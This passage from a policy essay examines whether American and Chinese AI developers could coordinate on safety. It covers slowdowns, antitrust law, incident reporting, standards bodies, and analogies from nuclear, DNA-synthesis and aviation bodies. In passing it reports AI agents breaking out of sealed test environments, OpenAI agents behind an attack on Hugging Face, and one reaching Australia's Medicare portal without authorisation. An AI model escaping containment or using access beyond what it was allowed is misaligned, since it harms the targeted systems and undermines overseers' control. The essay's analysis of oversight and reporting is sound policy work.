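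Embedded evaluators could see whether engineers are using a new model in research. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have let any in, and a Chinese company might not trust evaluators working in America. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying Accenture, which owns its first embedded evaluator, $1 billion over five years. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks American developers have given evaluators less than the "employee-like" access they promised.

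Cheating would also have to be detected quickly. If a Chinese developer cheated and the Americans found out nine months later, returning to the race might not undo what the cheater had gained. A real agreement would need more than two members, and a single developer that cheated might be enough to make the others abandon it. If ten developers were each independently 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all ten complied would be only about 60 per cent (0.95 to the power of 10).

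The last row of the table is more encouraging. A developer that fears an accident with its own model gains less from racing in secret, so even weak inspections might deter it from cheating. If the Chinese developer ran the Californian developer's test and saw its own agent break out, it might conclude that racing was riskier than it had thought. Engineers who exchange warnings could thus make a later slowdown easier to sustain without discussing one. But Chinese developers have already published reports of some escapes by their own agents and still released new models at a rapid pace.

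### What would China gain?

A Chinese developer might be reluctant to slow down even if it shared Amodei's fears, because an equal slowdown would keep the company in second place there. Amodei wants more than an equal slowdown. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to withhold chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on chip smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. In the illustration, such measures lower the value of S for the Chinese side, so it needs closer watching to keep its promise.

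According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei estimated in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The slowdown he has in mind would gain a year or two. If American companies lost that much time and Chinese companies lost none, the lead would be gone. He therefore needs China either to agree to slow down or to be unable to keep up.

The problem may be smaller than this for two reasons. First, Chinese developers may depend partly on American progress, through published research or distillation, in which case a slower American frontier would slow them down too. The evidence on distillation is too weak to settle this. Second, thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether Chinese companies could push the frontier forward themselves. The eight-month gap that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro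 is consistent with Amodei's estimate, but it may understate the American lead in advancing the frontier, because catching up with an existing model is probably easier than building the first of its kind.

TechRadar reports that Amodei briefly considered a global pause by agreement between governments and called it unlikely. In November he described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi points out that this leaves open whether Amodei would support a pause that China had joined. This matters to a Chinese company deciding whether the offer is sincere. If China joined, the fear of falling behind it would no longer be a reason to oppose a pause, but Amodei would still have his other reasons, which are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely.

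### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Competition law treats competitors who jointly limit their output much more harshly than competitors who write a safety standard. Companies that limit output together can raise prices and stop competing with each other, and their customers may never learn what they would otherwise have been offered.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and simple limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Under the alternative, the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. The law firm thinks a court would view an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from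 joint safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies could not defend an agreement just by arguing that competition is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this defence. AI developers can point to more specific evidence, such as the Hugging Face attack, but they would face a similar difficulty if they agreed to compete less.

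Holland & Knight also discusses a checkpoint, under which a developer whose model shows a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given rate, must meet agreed safety requirements before going further. This resembles a safety standard because it doesn't set a common speed, and a developer that meets the requirements quickly loses little time. But if the companies choose requirements that none of them can meet for a year, they have in effect agreed to stop for a year. A court would probably ask how the companies chose the requirements.

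The laws of the European Union and China raise similar problems:

- Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development". An agreement can escape the ban if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies would have to argue that safer development is a form of progress.
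- Article 17 of China's Anti-Monopoly Law prohibits competitors from jointly limiting output or the development of new technology and products. Article 20 can exempt agreements that unify standards or serve the public interest, if the companies show that competition remains and consumers benefit. A common test for escaping agents would fit this exemption more easily than a joint delay.

An American exemption would therefore not be enough for an agreement with DeepSeek. Each company would need to know that the authorities in the other's market would also tolerate the agreement.

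For coordination between American companies, Amodei suggests in a footnote quoted by Holland & Knight that some of it might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Accounts differ on what he is asking for. Miller describes a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development, while PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes a narrow one for developing safety standards together. This matters because companies can already do much of the standards work lawfully. The American National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection, though Holland & Knight considers it only partial. Companies most need an exemption for limits on pace, but that is also the exemption the public has most reason to be wary of.

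Congress had considered the idea before Amodei's essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The effort is associated with Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The exemption's fate is uncertain. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) reports that on 23 November negotiators were still working on the defence bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. Its account of the negotiations concerns limits on chip exports and does not mention an antitrust exemption.

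Even if Congress passes an exemption, it may be too narrow to help much with cooperation with China. For example, an exemption for sharing information about Chinese espionage would help American companies report distillation to each other through the Frontier Model Forum, but it wouldn't help the Californian developer reach any agreement with a Chinese competitor.

For now, the developers have legally safer choices. Each can slow down on its own, and they can write tests together while deciding separately when to release their models. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law, since American companies may lobby together even for rules that would restrict competition. The mandatory waiting period Amodei proposes would make a joint promise unnecessary within the United States, but it would not bind Chinese developers at home.

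### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Even a lawful slowdown might mostly help the companies that are already ahead. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear that an antitrust waiver would have this effect. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel and argues that only rich, established companies could afford the rules. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar objection after the November essay. He thinks rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

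Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked for a slowdown. He thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but the industry should not regulate itself. The DeepSeek engineer who doubted that American companies would keep AI affordable had a similar worry, so Americans are not the only people with this concern.

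Amodei replies that voluntary measures are not enough and that the law should apply only to frontier companies. This would spare most start-ups, at least until they became good enough to compete with Anthropic. The effect on companies in second place depends on how the limits work. Anthropic's own rule imposes a waiting period on new models that advance the frontier. This slows the leader and leaves followers free to catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel of leaders would want. With a fixed capability threshold, however, a developer that reached it two years after Anthropic would have to satisfy requirements that Anthropic may never have faced at the same level. If that developer were Chinese, it could reasonably suspect that the requirements were meant to keep it behind.

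A Chinese developer negotiating a slowdown might therefore be more willing to accept a waiting period for whoever is ahead than the same threshold for everyone. American companies would find a waiting period hard to accept because they would give up some of the lead that Amodei wants to preserve.

### One company's promise

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

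The new rule is understandable for a company that believes a less careful competitor would take its place. But if every developer adopted it, only one with a significant lead would ever have to pause, and Amodei himself says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months do not count as significant, nobody would pause, even if every developer were convinced of the danger and willing to stop together. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which developers promised to stop at an intolerable risk, with no exception for those with competitors close behind.

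Companies still slow down a little on their own. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also now keeps new frontier models out of research on future ones for 14 days, except for safety work. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

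Anthropic waits 14 days alone but wants the law to require 60 to 90. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer it would wait if its American competitors had to do the same. It could try to reach 60 days without a law by announcing that it will wait that long as long as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each publicly commit to the same. The companies would not have to meet, and a Chinese developer could join by publishing one sentence.

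Even an offer to wait for safety reasons carries a legal risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis had used a public call with investors to offer its only major competitor an end to a price war. Offering to wait for safety reasons is different from offering to raise prices, but Anthropic's lawyers would probably want the regulator's opinion before the company made such an offer.

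## What do company-led safety bodies in other industries show?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, thinks AI companies can already coordinate on safety without an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that he said on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI had been in contact with Anthropic and Google DeepMind about coordinating on safety for several weeks, and that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Companies that run nuclear reactors or make synthetic DNA also cooperate on safety, and their experience is closer to the Californian developer's problem because their safety bodies have members from rival countries.

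| Question | Nuclear reactors | Synthetic DNA | American aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the cooperation? | The Chernobyl disaster | A reporter's order for smallpox DNA | A crash that an earlier warning might have prevented |
| What did governments do? | Agreed binding conventions of their own | Issued guidance and favoured companies that screen orders | Set up the reporting system and promised limited immunity |
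| What do members share? | Inspectors and lessons from past events | A method for screening orders and customers | Incident reports and flight data, without names |
| What happens to a member that breaks the rules? | Pressure from other operators | Possibly nothing | The regulator can punish it |
| Has safety improved? | Hard to tell from outside | Unknown | Yes, though sharing is only one of the causes |

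### Reactor operators and the Cold War

The 1986 Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe and damaged nuclear power's reputation everywhere, so Western operators couldn't treat it as only a Soviet problem. On 15 May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). According to WANO, the leaders of every commercial reactor in the world took part. Its more than 125 members now run over 460 reactors.

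Governments also cooperated on nuclear safety. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues write that Chernobyl led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gave governments a place to negotiate them. Some of the largest operators, such as EDF in France and Rosenergoatom in Russia, are also state-owned. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is therefore a weak precedent for companies that act while their governments can't agree.

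WANO's main tool is the peer review. A plant has one every four years, and a new reactor also has one before it starts up, according to World Nuclear News' *Leningrad II-2 passes WANO pre-start peer review*. Reviewers from other members' plants watch the staff at work, read technical documents, and compare what they see with WANO's criteria and the best practice elsewhere. At Russia's Novovoronezh plant, 12 experts spent two weeks reviewing 12 areas of work, including repairs, radiation protection and training, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A team may return later to check whether the plant has followed the recommendations.

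The public does not see WANO's findings. The IAEA has to publish what its own review missions find, but WANO argues in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that confidentiality lets its reviewers be "far more aggressive and forthright" about weak plants. Chief executives discuss the industry's performance openly with each other at WANO's general meetings, so one who runs a bad plant may have to explain it to the others. It is unclear what a member risks, beyond embarrassment, by ignoring WANO's advice. Membership is voluntary but carries standards and obligations, and WANO is not publicly known to have expelled anyone.

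The same confidentiality makes it hard to tell how much safer WANO has made reactors. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, was a member when three of the plant's reactors melted down in 2011. WANO then set up a commission of 14 chief executives and other senior managers from 12 countries to look for lessons from the accident and ways to strengthen WANO itself. Operators can also publicise only the good parts of a review. After a review of its floating nuclear plant in the Arctic, the Russian state company Rosatom announced that the reviewers had found fewer areas for improvement than in 2022 (World Nuclear News' *Peer review of floating nuclear plant*), but outsiders can't check what those areas were in either review.

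Russia's operator stayed in WANO after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Ukraine's plants left the regional centre in Moscow, which they had belonged to since 1989. WANO's board moved their operator, Energoatom, to the Paris Centre on 31 March (Interfax, *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center*, 2022). The war was not the only reason, since Energoatom had already arranged in October 2019 for Paris to carry out its reviews from 2022 (World Nuclear News, *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*). The closed Chernobyl plant also moved to Paris in July 2022. It had asked to leave the Moscow Centre because the centre had not condemned Russia's conduct at Ukrainian nuclear sites (Espreso, *Chernobyl moves from Moscow's remit to Paris'*, 2022).

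In 2026 WANO's *Governance and structure* still listed the director general of Rosenergoatom as a governor. By contrast, the members of WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, decided in spring 2022 not to invite their Russian and Belarusian counterparts until further notice. The operators thus kept up a relationship that regulators had suspended, which is encouraging for AI companies.

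Russian plants may now see fewer Western experts. Atom Media's *WANO peer review mission to the world's only floating nuclear power plant* reports that Chinese and Russian experts carried out a follow-up review of the floating plant. In April 2026, a meeting at Novovoronezh on repair documents brought together plants from Russia, India, China, Turkey, Armenia and Belarus (Construction World's *Global Nuclear Experts Collaborate on Equipment Repair* (2026)). Two events don't prove a trend, but if there is one, Russia has kept its WANO membership and lost some of the outside criticism that makes membership useful. China is in a better position because China General Nuclear is a member of the Paris Centre, alongside EDF and Energoatom (WANO's *Paris Centre*), and another Chinese operator has a governor for the Moscow Centre.

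### DNA makers in America and China

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat, as EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts. The delivery showed how little some companies checked their orders. A single careful company couldn't solve the problem, because a customer it turned away could go to a competitor.

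In 2009 five of the largest gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed to screen orders in the same way. According to IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, each member compares the complete sequence of every gene order with the consortium's own database of regulated pathogens and at least one international sequence database. Members also vet their customers. They share a rule for deciding what not to sell without sharing their production methods.

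GenScript, which has had its research and manufacturing headquarters in the Chinese city of Nanjing since 2004, was one of the five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The gene synthesis business of BGI, another Chinese company, had joined by April 2017, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). American and Chinese competitors have therefore been committed to the same safety checks for years without a treaty between their governments.

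The US Commerce Department added BGI units to the Entity List in 2020 and 2023, but there is no public sign that this or any other American measure drove a Chinese company out of the IGSC. In 2026, GenScript was still advertising that it had co-founded the consortium. The IGSC publishes its protocol, and American export controls generally don't cover published material, so a listed Chinese company may still be able to apply it. BGI says that it and China's National Institute of Metrology also developed an international standard for synthetic genes, ISO 20688-2:2024, that covers biosecurity as well as quality.

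The IGSC's share of the market is uncertain. The founders put their joint share of world capacity at about 80 per cent (Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, 2009). The American research organisation Battelle gives the same figure for the members in *Who are the Organizations Behind Biosecurity Control Lists?*, although the IGSC had grown from five members to 23 by 2022. Either the rest of the market grew just as fast, or people have kept repeating the founders' estimate.

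Enforcement is weaker than in WANO. When a company joins, it has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that nobody is required to test it again. A member that later stopped screening to save money might never be caught. It is also hard to know how many dangerous orders the screening has prevented, since a would-be attacker can give up or go elsewhere without anyone knowing.

The American government supported the companies' work. Its health department issued guidance for DNA providers, and the IGSC's protocol helps members follow it. Under a framework based on Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, federal agencies were to require researchers who spend certain federal funds to buy from providers that screen (Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*). Such a rule brings some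 customers to companies that pay for screening, whereas no American or Chinese AI developer can currently expect extra sales for warning a foreign competitor.

### What the airline comparison leaves out

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no routine way to warn TWA's. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 to collect reports of such incidents and pass them on. The Californian developer is now in much the same position as United was in 1974.

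In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, explains why he reported a mistake to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he flew into controlled airspace he had been told to avoid. NASA, unlike the FAA, has no power to punish pilots, and it protected his identity. Because he had filed promptly, he also got limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. The reports stay confidential, but every pilot can read the lessons in NASA's bulletins and database.

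Airlines have also pooled flight data and staff reports since 2007, through a programme that the FAA set up with the industry. MITRE, a non-profit, holds the data and removes identifying details. An airline can learn that its crews make unstable landing approaches more often than average, but not which competitor does worst.

Aviation has the best safety record of the three industries. Higgins's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* puts the risk of dying on an American airline over the past five years at almost zero. Better aircraft, training and regulation also contributed, so it is hard to say how much is due to sharing. The system still fails sometimes. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington, despite what AIwire's *Harnessing AI for Aviation Safety* (2025) describes as numerous protections.

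OpenAI and Anthropic can share information as airlines do, but only the state can grant them immunity, and American regulators don't seem eager to. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption for safety work, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. He suspects the companies of trying to keep out challengers. The exemption proposed by Senators Banks and Schiff would cover information about loss of control and cyber and biological threats, but also about attempts by Chinese companies to take data.

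Immunity is even harder to arrange across a border. The FAA can promise not to punish a pilot under its own rules, but an American promise of immunity would do little to protect a DeepSeek engineer in China who reported a failure to an international body. Nor would a Chinese promise protect OpenAI from a lawsuit in California. Each government would have to protect its own companies when they report.

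By August 2026 the Linux Foundation had published a proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect reports mainly about AI security incidents. Accascina likes the idea but objects that the participating organisations would control it, with governments only as observers and no public body in NASA's role. Justin Flores, a reader commenting under his article, raises the harder problem that AI developers have less reason than pilots to report their own mistakes. Controllers can see on radar that a pilot has strayed, so pilots report partly because someone may have noticed already, but often only the developer knows what an AI agent did. Developers would have more reason to report if outside evaluators or better monitoring raised the chance that somebody else would find out.

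### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Reactor operators have fewer reasons to withhold safety knowledge from each other than AI developers do. An operator in Spain can teach one in Japan to maintain its pumps without losing customers, because they sell electricity in different markets. Reviewers also learn few military secrets from watching a maintenance crew. OpenAI and DeepSeek, by contrast, sell similar products around the world and compete for political support, and some safety findings would also improve a competitor's model.

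AI developers also share a reputation, but less than nuclear operators do. After Chernobyl, many people blamed nuclear power, not just Soviet reactors. After an accident with a Chinese model, American politicians might blame China and recommend American models, which would benefit an American developer. The Hugging Face attack had a small effect in the opposite direction, because the defenders ended up relying on a Chinese model.

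WANO's four-year review cycle would not suit AI either. A developer first reviewed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not have had its second review until November 2026, after replacing its models many times. A review could still examine things that change more slowly, such as how the company monitors its agents and who can stop a training run.

The IGSC may be the best example for American and Chinese developers to follow. Its members are competitors with trade secrets, and it began with five companies agreeing on a rule about dangerous customers. Developers could likewise agree on which requests about pathogens or cyberattacks require them to check who is asking. They could do this without explaining how their models work. They could also improve on the IGSC by regularly testing each other with fake requests, much as the reporter tested the DNA companies. But the rule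 would only work for models that developers run on their own servers. The leading Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and once someone has downloaded such a model, the developer can't check who is using it.

Software companies compete fiercely but still tell each other about vulnerabilities. An Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4j flaw to an American foundation, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks. Companies share flaws because a report helps the recipient repair a product but teaches it little about building a better one, and because the finder often uses the same software and wants it repaired. Competition is therefore a weak reason to doubt that AI companies would share findings like the Californian developer's escape method, but a much stronger one when the finding is a new way to train reliable agents, which a competitor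 could sell.

The history of software also shows that a warning alone can achieve little. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry attack used two months later. Wilkinson and colleagues report that WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, because many organisations, including parts of Britain's National Health Service, had not installed the fix. People who run old copies of an open-weight model may be just as slow to act on a warning.

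### Does it take a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that lasting regimes rarely come from foresight alone and are "more often forged in the wake of systemic failure", so they think rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. Aviation fits this pattern. Many of its safety innovations were responses to fatal accidents, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022).

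But this doesn't mean that a failure will usually produce a regime. Of the three crises that Wilkinson and colleagues examine in detail, only the financial crisis of 2007–08 clearly produced strong international rules. It led governments to create the Financial Stability Board and agree on the Basel III rules for banks. The WannaCry cyberattack brought reforms in Britain but little international governance, because no institution had the authority to act. In the COVID-19 pandemic, countries mostly acted separately. The three cases are not a random sample, since Wilkinson and colleagues chose them to illustrate different kinds of response. They accept that crises have not reliably led to good governance.

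A small failure can also prompt companies to cooperate. One parcel of DNA helped start the IGSC, perhaps because the remedy was cheap and five companies had most of the market. Companies probably need a bigger shock before they accept something expensive, such as foreign inspectors.

The Hugging Face attack and the disclosures after it seem to have changed some American companies' behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI promised to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026), though no law requires this and OpenAI can drop the promise. The SAFE proposal and OpenAI's contacts with Anthropic and Google DeepMind are further signs of a change. None of these efforts is known to include a Chinese developer. The clearest cross-border result is the incident channel between the American and Chinese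 governments, but the attack may be only part of the reason it exists, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks on AI.

It is too early to conclude that the incidents will not lead to a joint body. Nuclear operators took three years after Chernobyl to found WANO, and the DNA companies also took about three years. By early December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack.

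Still, the conditions that helped in 2008 are mostly missing. The financial crisis hurt every major economy at once, and officials understood how it spread. The Hugging Face attack hurt one company and did no known damage in China. Politicians also disagree about whether AI poses a serious danger. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called the existential fears about AI "a hoax", according to Claims Journal.

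A worse incident might even drive the two countries apart. If an escaped American agent shut down a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might at first take it for a deliberate attack. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and could not have given China a reliable explanation before then.

Wilkinson and colleagues found that crises speed up existing institutions but rarely create new ones. They recommend that developers build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate in the United States, but there is no known agreement on whom it should call in China.

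## Can cooperation between companies become governance?

Cooperation between companies becomes governance when its rules bind others who never agreed to them, and when someone checks compliance and can punish a breach. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement doesn't meet this definition, because it is voluntary and covers only members.

Suppose the Californian developer turns its discovery into a test of whether an agent can break out of a sealed environment, and Anthropic and DeepSeek each announce that they will run it before every release. They are coordinating, and either could stop tomorrow. The test becomes governance when a start-up in Texas or Shenzhen that promised nothing has to pass it too, an inspector can see the results, and a company that fails can't release its model. Developers can't impose this on anyone, but they can produce material for others with more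 power to adopt. There are four main routes:

| Route | Case | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators or buyers adopt a voluntary standard | Chinese industry recommendations on algorithms | Every company the later regulations cover | The regulator | Legal penalties |
| Companies' reports feed the incident channel | The Hugging Face attack | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
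| Developers lead a standards body | The proposal by Demis Hassabis to the G7 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Outside auditors check developers | The White House accord of September 2026 | The six American companies that signed | An auditor that each company hires | Nothing under the accord itself |

### Standards that regulators or buyers adopt

Recommendations by working groups of the AIIA, the Chinese industry alliance, later became a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies outside the alliance had to obey those rules too, so in this case voluntary practice became governance. But China's industry ministry guides the alliance, and the rules apply only in China. Buyers can have a similar effect through contracts, for example by favouring DNA makers that screen orders.

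AI agents may be the best subject for a new standard. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2026, Debora Comparin told Global Times that Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on protocols and safeguards that let agents from different developers interact securely. Comparin co-chairs an initiative on trust and identity for people and AI agents at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. She has a professional interest in such standards, but her argument makes commercial sense.

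For example, when a Chinese shopping agent visits an American hotel's website, the hotel needs to know who runs the agent, whom it is acting for and how much it may spend. Under a common protocol, the agent would present a credential that the website can verify. If a developer ignored the protocol, its customers would soon complain that their agents couldn't book a room, so no government would need to make the developer comply. Companies are already working on related standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) mentions one for connecting models to outside tools and another for communication between agents.

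In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe how ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, began under American government oversight and later became accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet" instead. They take this as evidence that international rule-making by the people involved can last. As a warning, they note that engineers had to add security to the internet afterwards.

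That warning also applies to agents. Commercial pressure would spread the credential but not the escape test, because an agent that fails the escape test can still book a hotel room. An agent that has escaped also has no reason to show its credential. A safety test would spread only if an important buyer or distributor insisted on it.

Amazon, which offers Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers, could refuse to carry any model that fails a published escape test. Zhipu would then have to meet a standard it didn't choose, and Amazon could run the test itself. Amazon might lose customers to Microsoft and Google if it did this alone, and the three companies would need advice on competition law if they acted together.

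### Incident reports for an empty channel

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and Simon Hedlin, who researches AI policy, argued in October 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing receives from its own developers the information it would need to send through the incident channel between the two governments.

In the United States, a bill on reporting AI incidents and the broader FRONTIER Act have stalled in Congress. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways to report break-ins and other incidents, but it isn't a regulator and can't compel anyone to use them. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. Lee and Hedlin add that American developers released 59 notable models in a year and British developers one. The British institute tests American models too,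 so the contrast is less stark than these figures suggest, but its budget is still about six times CAISI's.

China has more regulation. Its internet regulator recently began to require behavioural controls, safety tests and ways to trace models. But some of the agencies that share oversight lack technical staff, and many of the best experts work at private research institutes that can't demand access to a company's strongest models or its internal records.

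Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge reached a similar conclusion in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He thinks both governments first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then need to agree on when to tell each other. He sees an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

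The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would not meet Triolo's as he worded it, because Australia is not one of the two countries. A flaw that engineers find in a test, before it causes any harm, would meet neither threshold.

Developers could start to fill the gap without a new law. American companies could agree on a reporting threshold and a standard form, send each qualifying report to their own government, and mark which parts officials may pass to Beijing. Chinese developers could do the same at home. After a year, both governments would have cases to study and a tested threshold. If Congress then made the form compulsory, the reporting would become governance, because it would also cover companies that had not volunteered.

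Companies may well decide not to report. A report carries the same legal and reputational risks as a warning to a competitor, and the company can't control who in the other country's government reads it. Lee and Hedlin write that officials in China have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, so a developer there might also worry that an honest report would delay its next model. Mandatory reporting would remove only the disadvantage of being the one company that reports. Solving the other problems requires limits on how officials and courts may use the reports.

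OpenAI's promise to disclose safety incidents promptly is the closest thing so far to voluntary reporting. Its disclosures will be public, so Chinese engineers can read them without the channel, which would be useful for details that OpenAI can't safely publish.

### A standards body led by developers

In June 2026, the heads of several AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community". Amodei urged the governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". Both had a commercial reason to favor common rules, since a global company spends less on complying with one set of rules than with many.

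Brookings recommends that the G7 accept the offer with two changes: governments and civil society should take part, and the results should be enforceable. It also wants the standards to cover how companies behave in the market, such as whether they give smaller developers access to computing power. If the body dealt only with technical questions, it would solve the companies' problems and let governments appear to be acting.

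Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that don't comply risk a blacklisting that hurts them in financial markets. National bank regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both are good examples of standards with consequences, but they support the amended proposal more than the original one, because governments and central banks wrote the rules and the banks did not lead the process.

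The precedents are also more encouraging about China than Hassabis's wording. China joined the task force in 2007 and the Basel Committee in 2009, in time to help write Basel III. A body that starts among American allies can therefore admit China later. However, China wanted its banks to have access to international finance, and an AI standards body probably could not offer anything as valuable.

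Beijing opposes closed and exclusive groupings, as its response to the San Francisco Declaration showed. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a Chinese state media article that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The objection is partly self-interested, since China has its own grouping, but it points to a real weakness in Hassabis's plan. Chinese developers would have no say in the standards and no duty to follow them, and the body would lack their engineers' knowledge of open-weight models.

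A Chinese invitation from July 2026 is more open, at least in principle. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank, called at an ITU summit in Geneva for organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing models. An American developer could offer a published test without joining either country's bloc, but it should first find out who decides what goes into the collection.

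Washington would probably object to a new body with a large mandate. In February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) listed "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of Michael Kratsios's speech at the summit. A committee that writes one test for AI agents, inside a standards organisation where both countries already have members, has a better chance.

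### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese company signed it. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems.
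2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and sees that the company acts on them.

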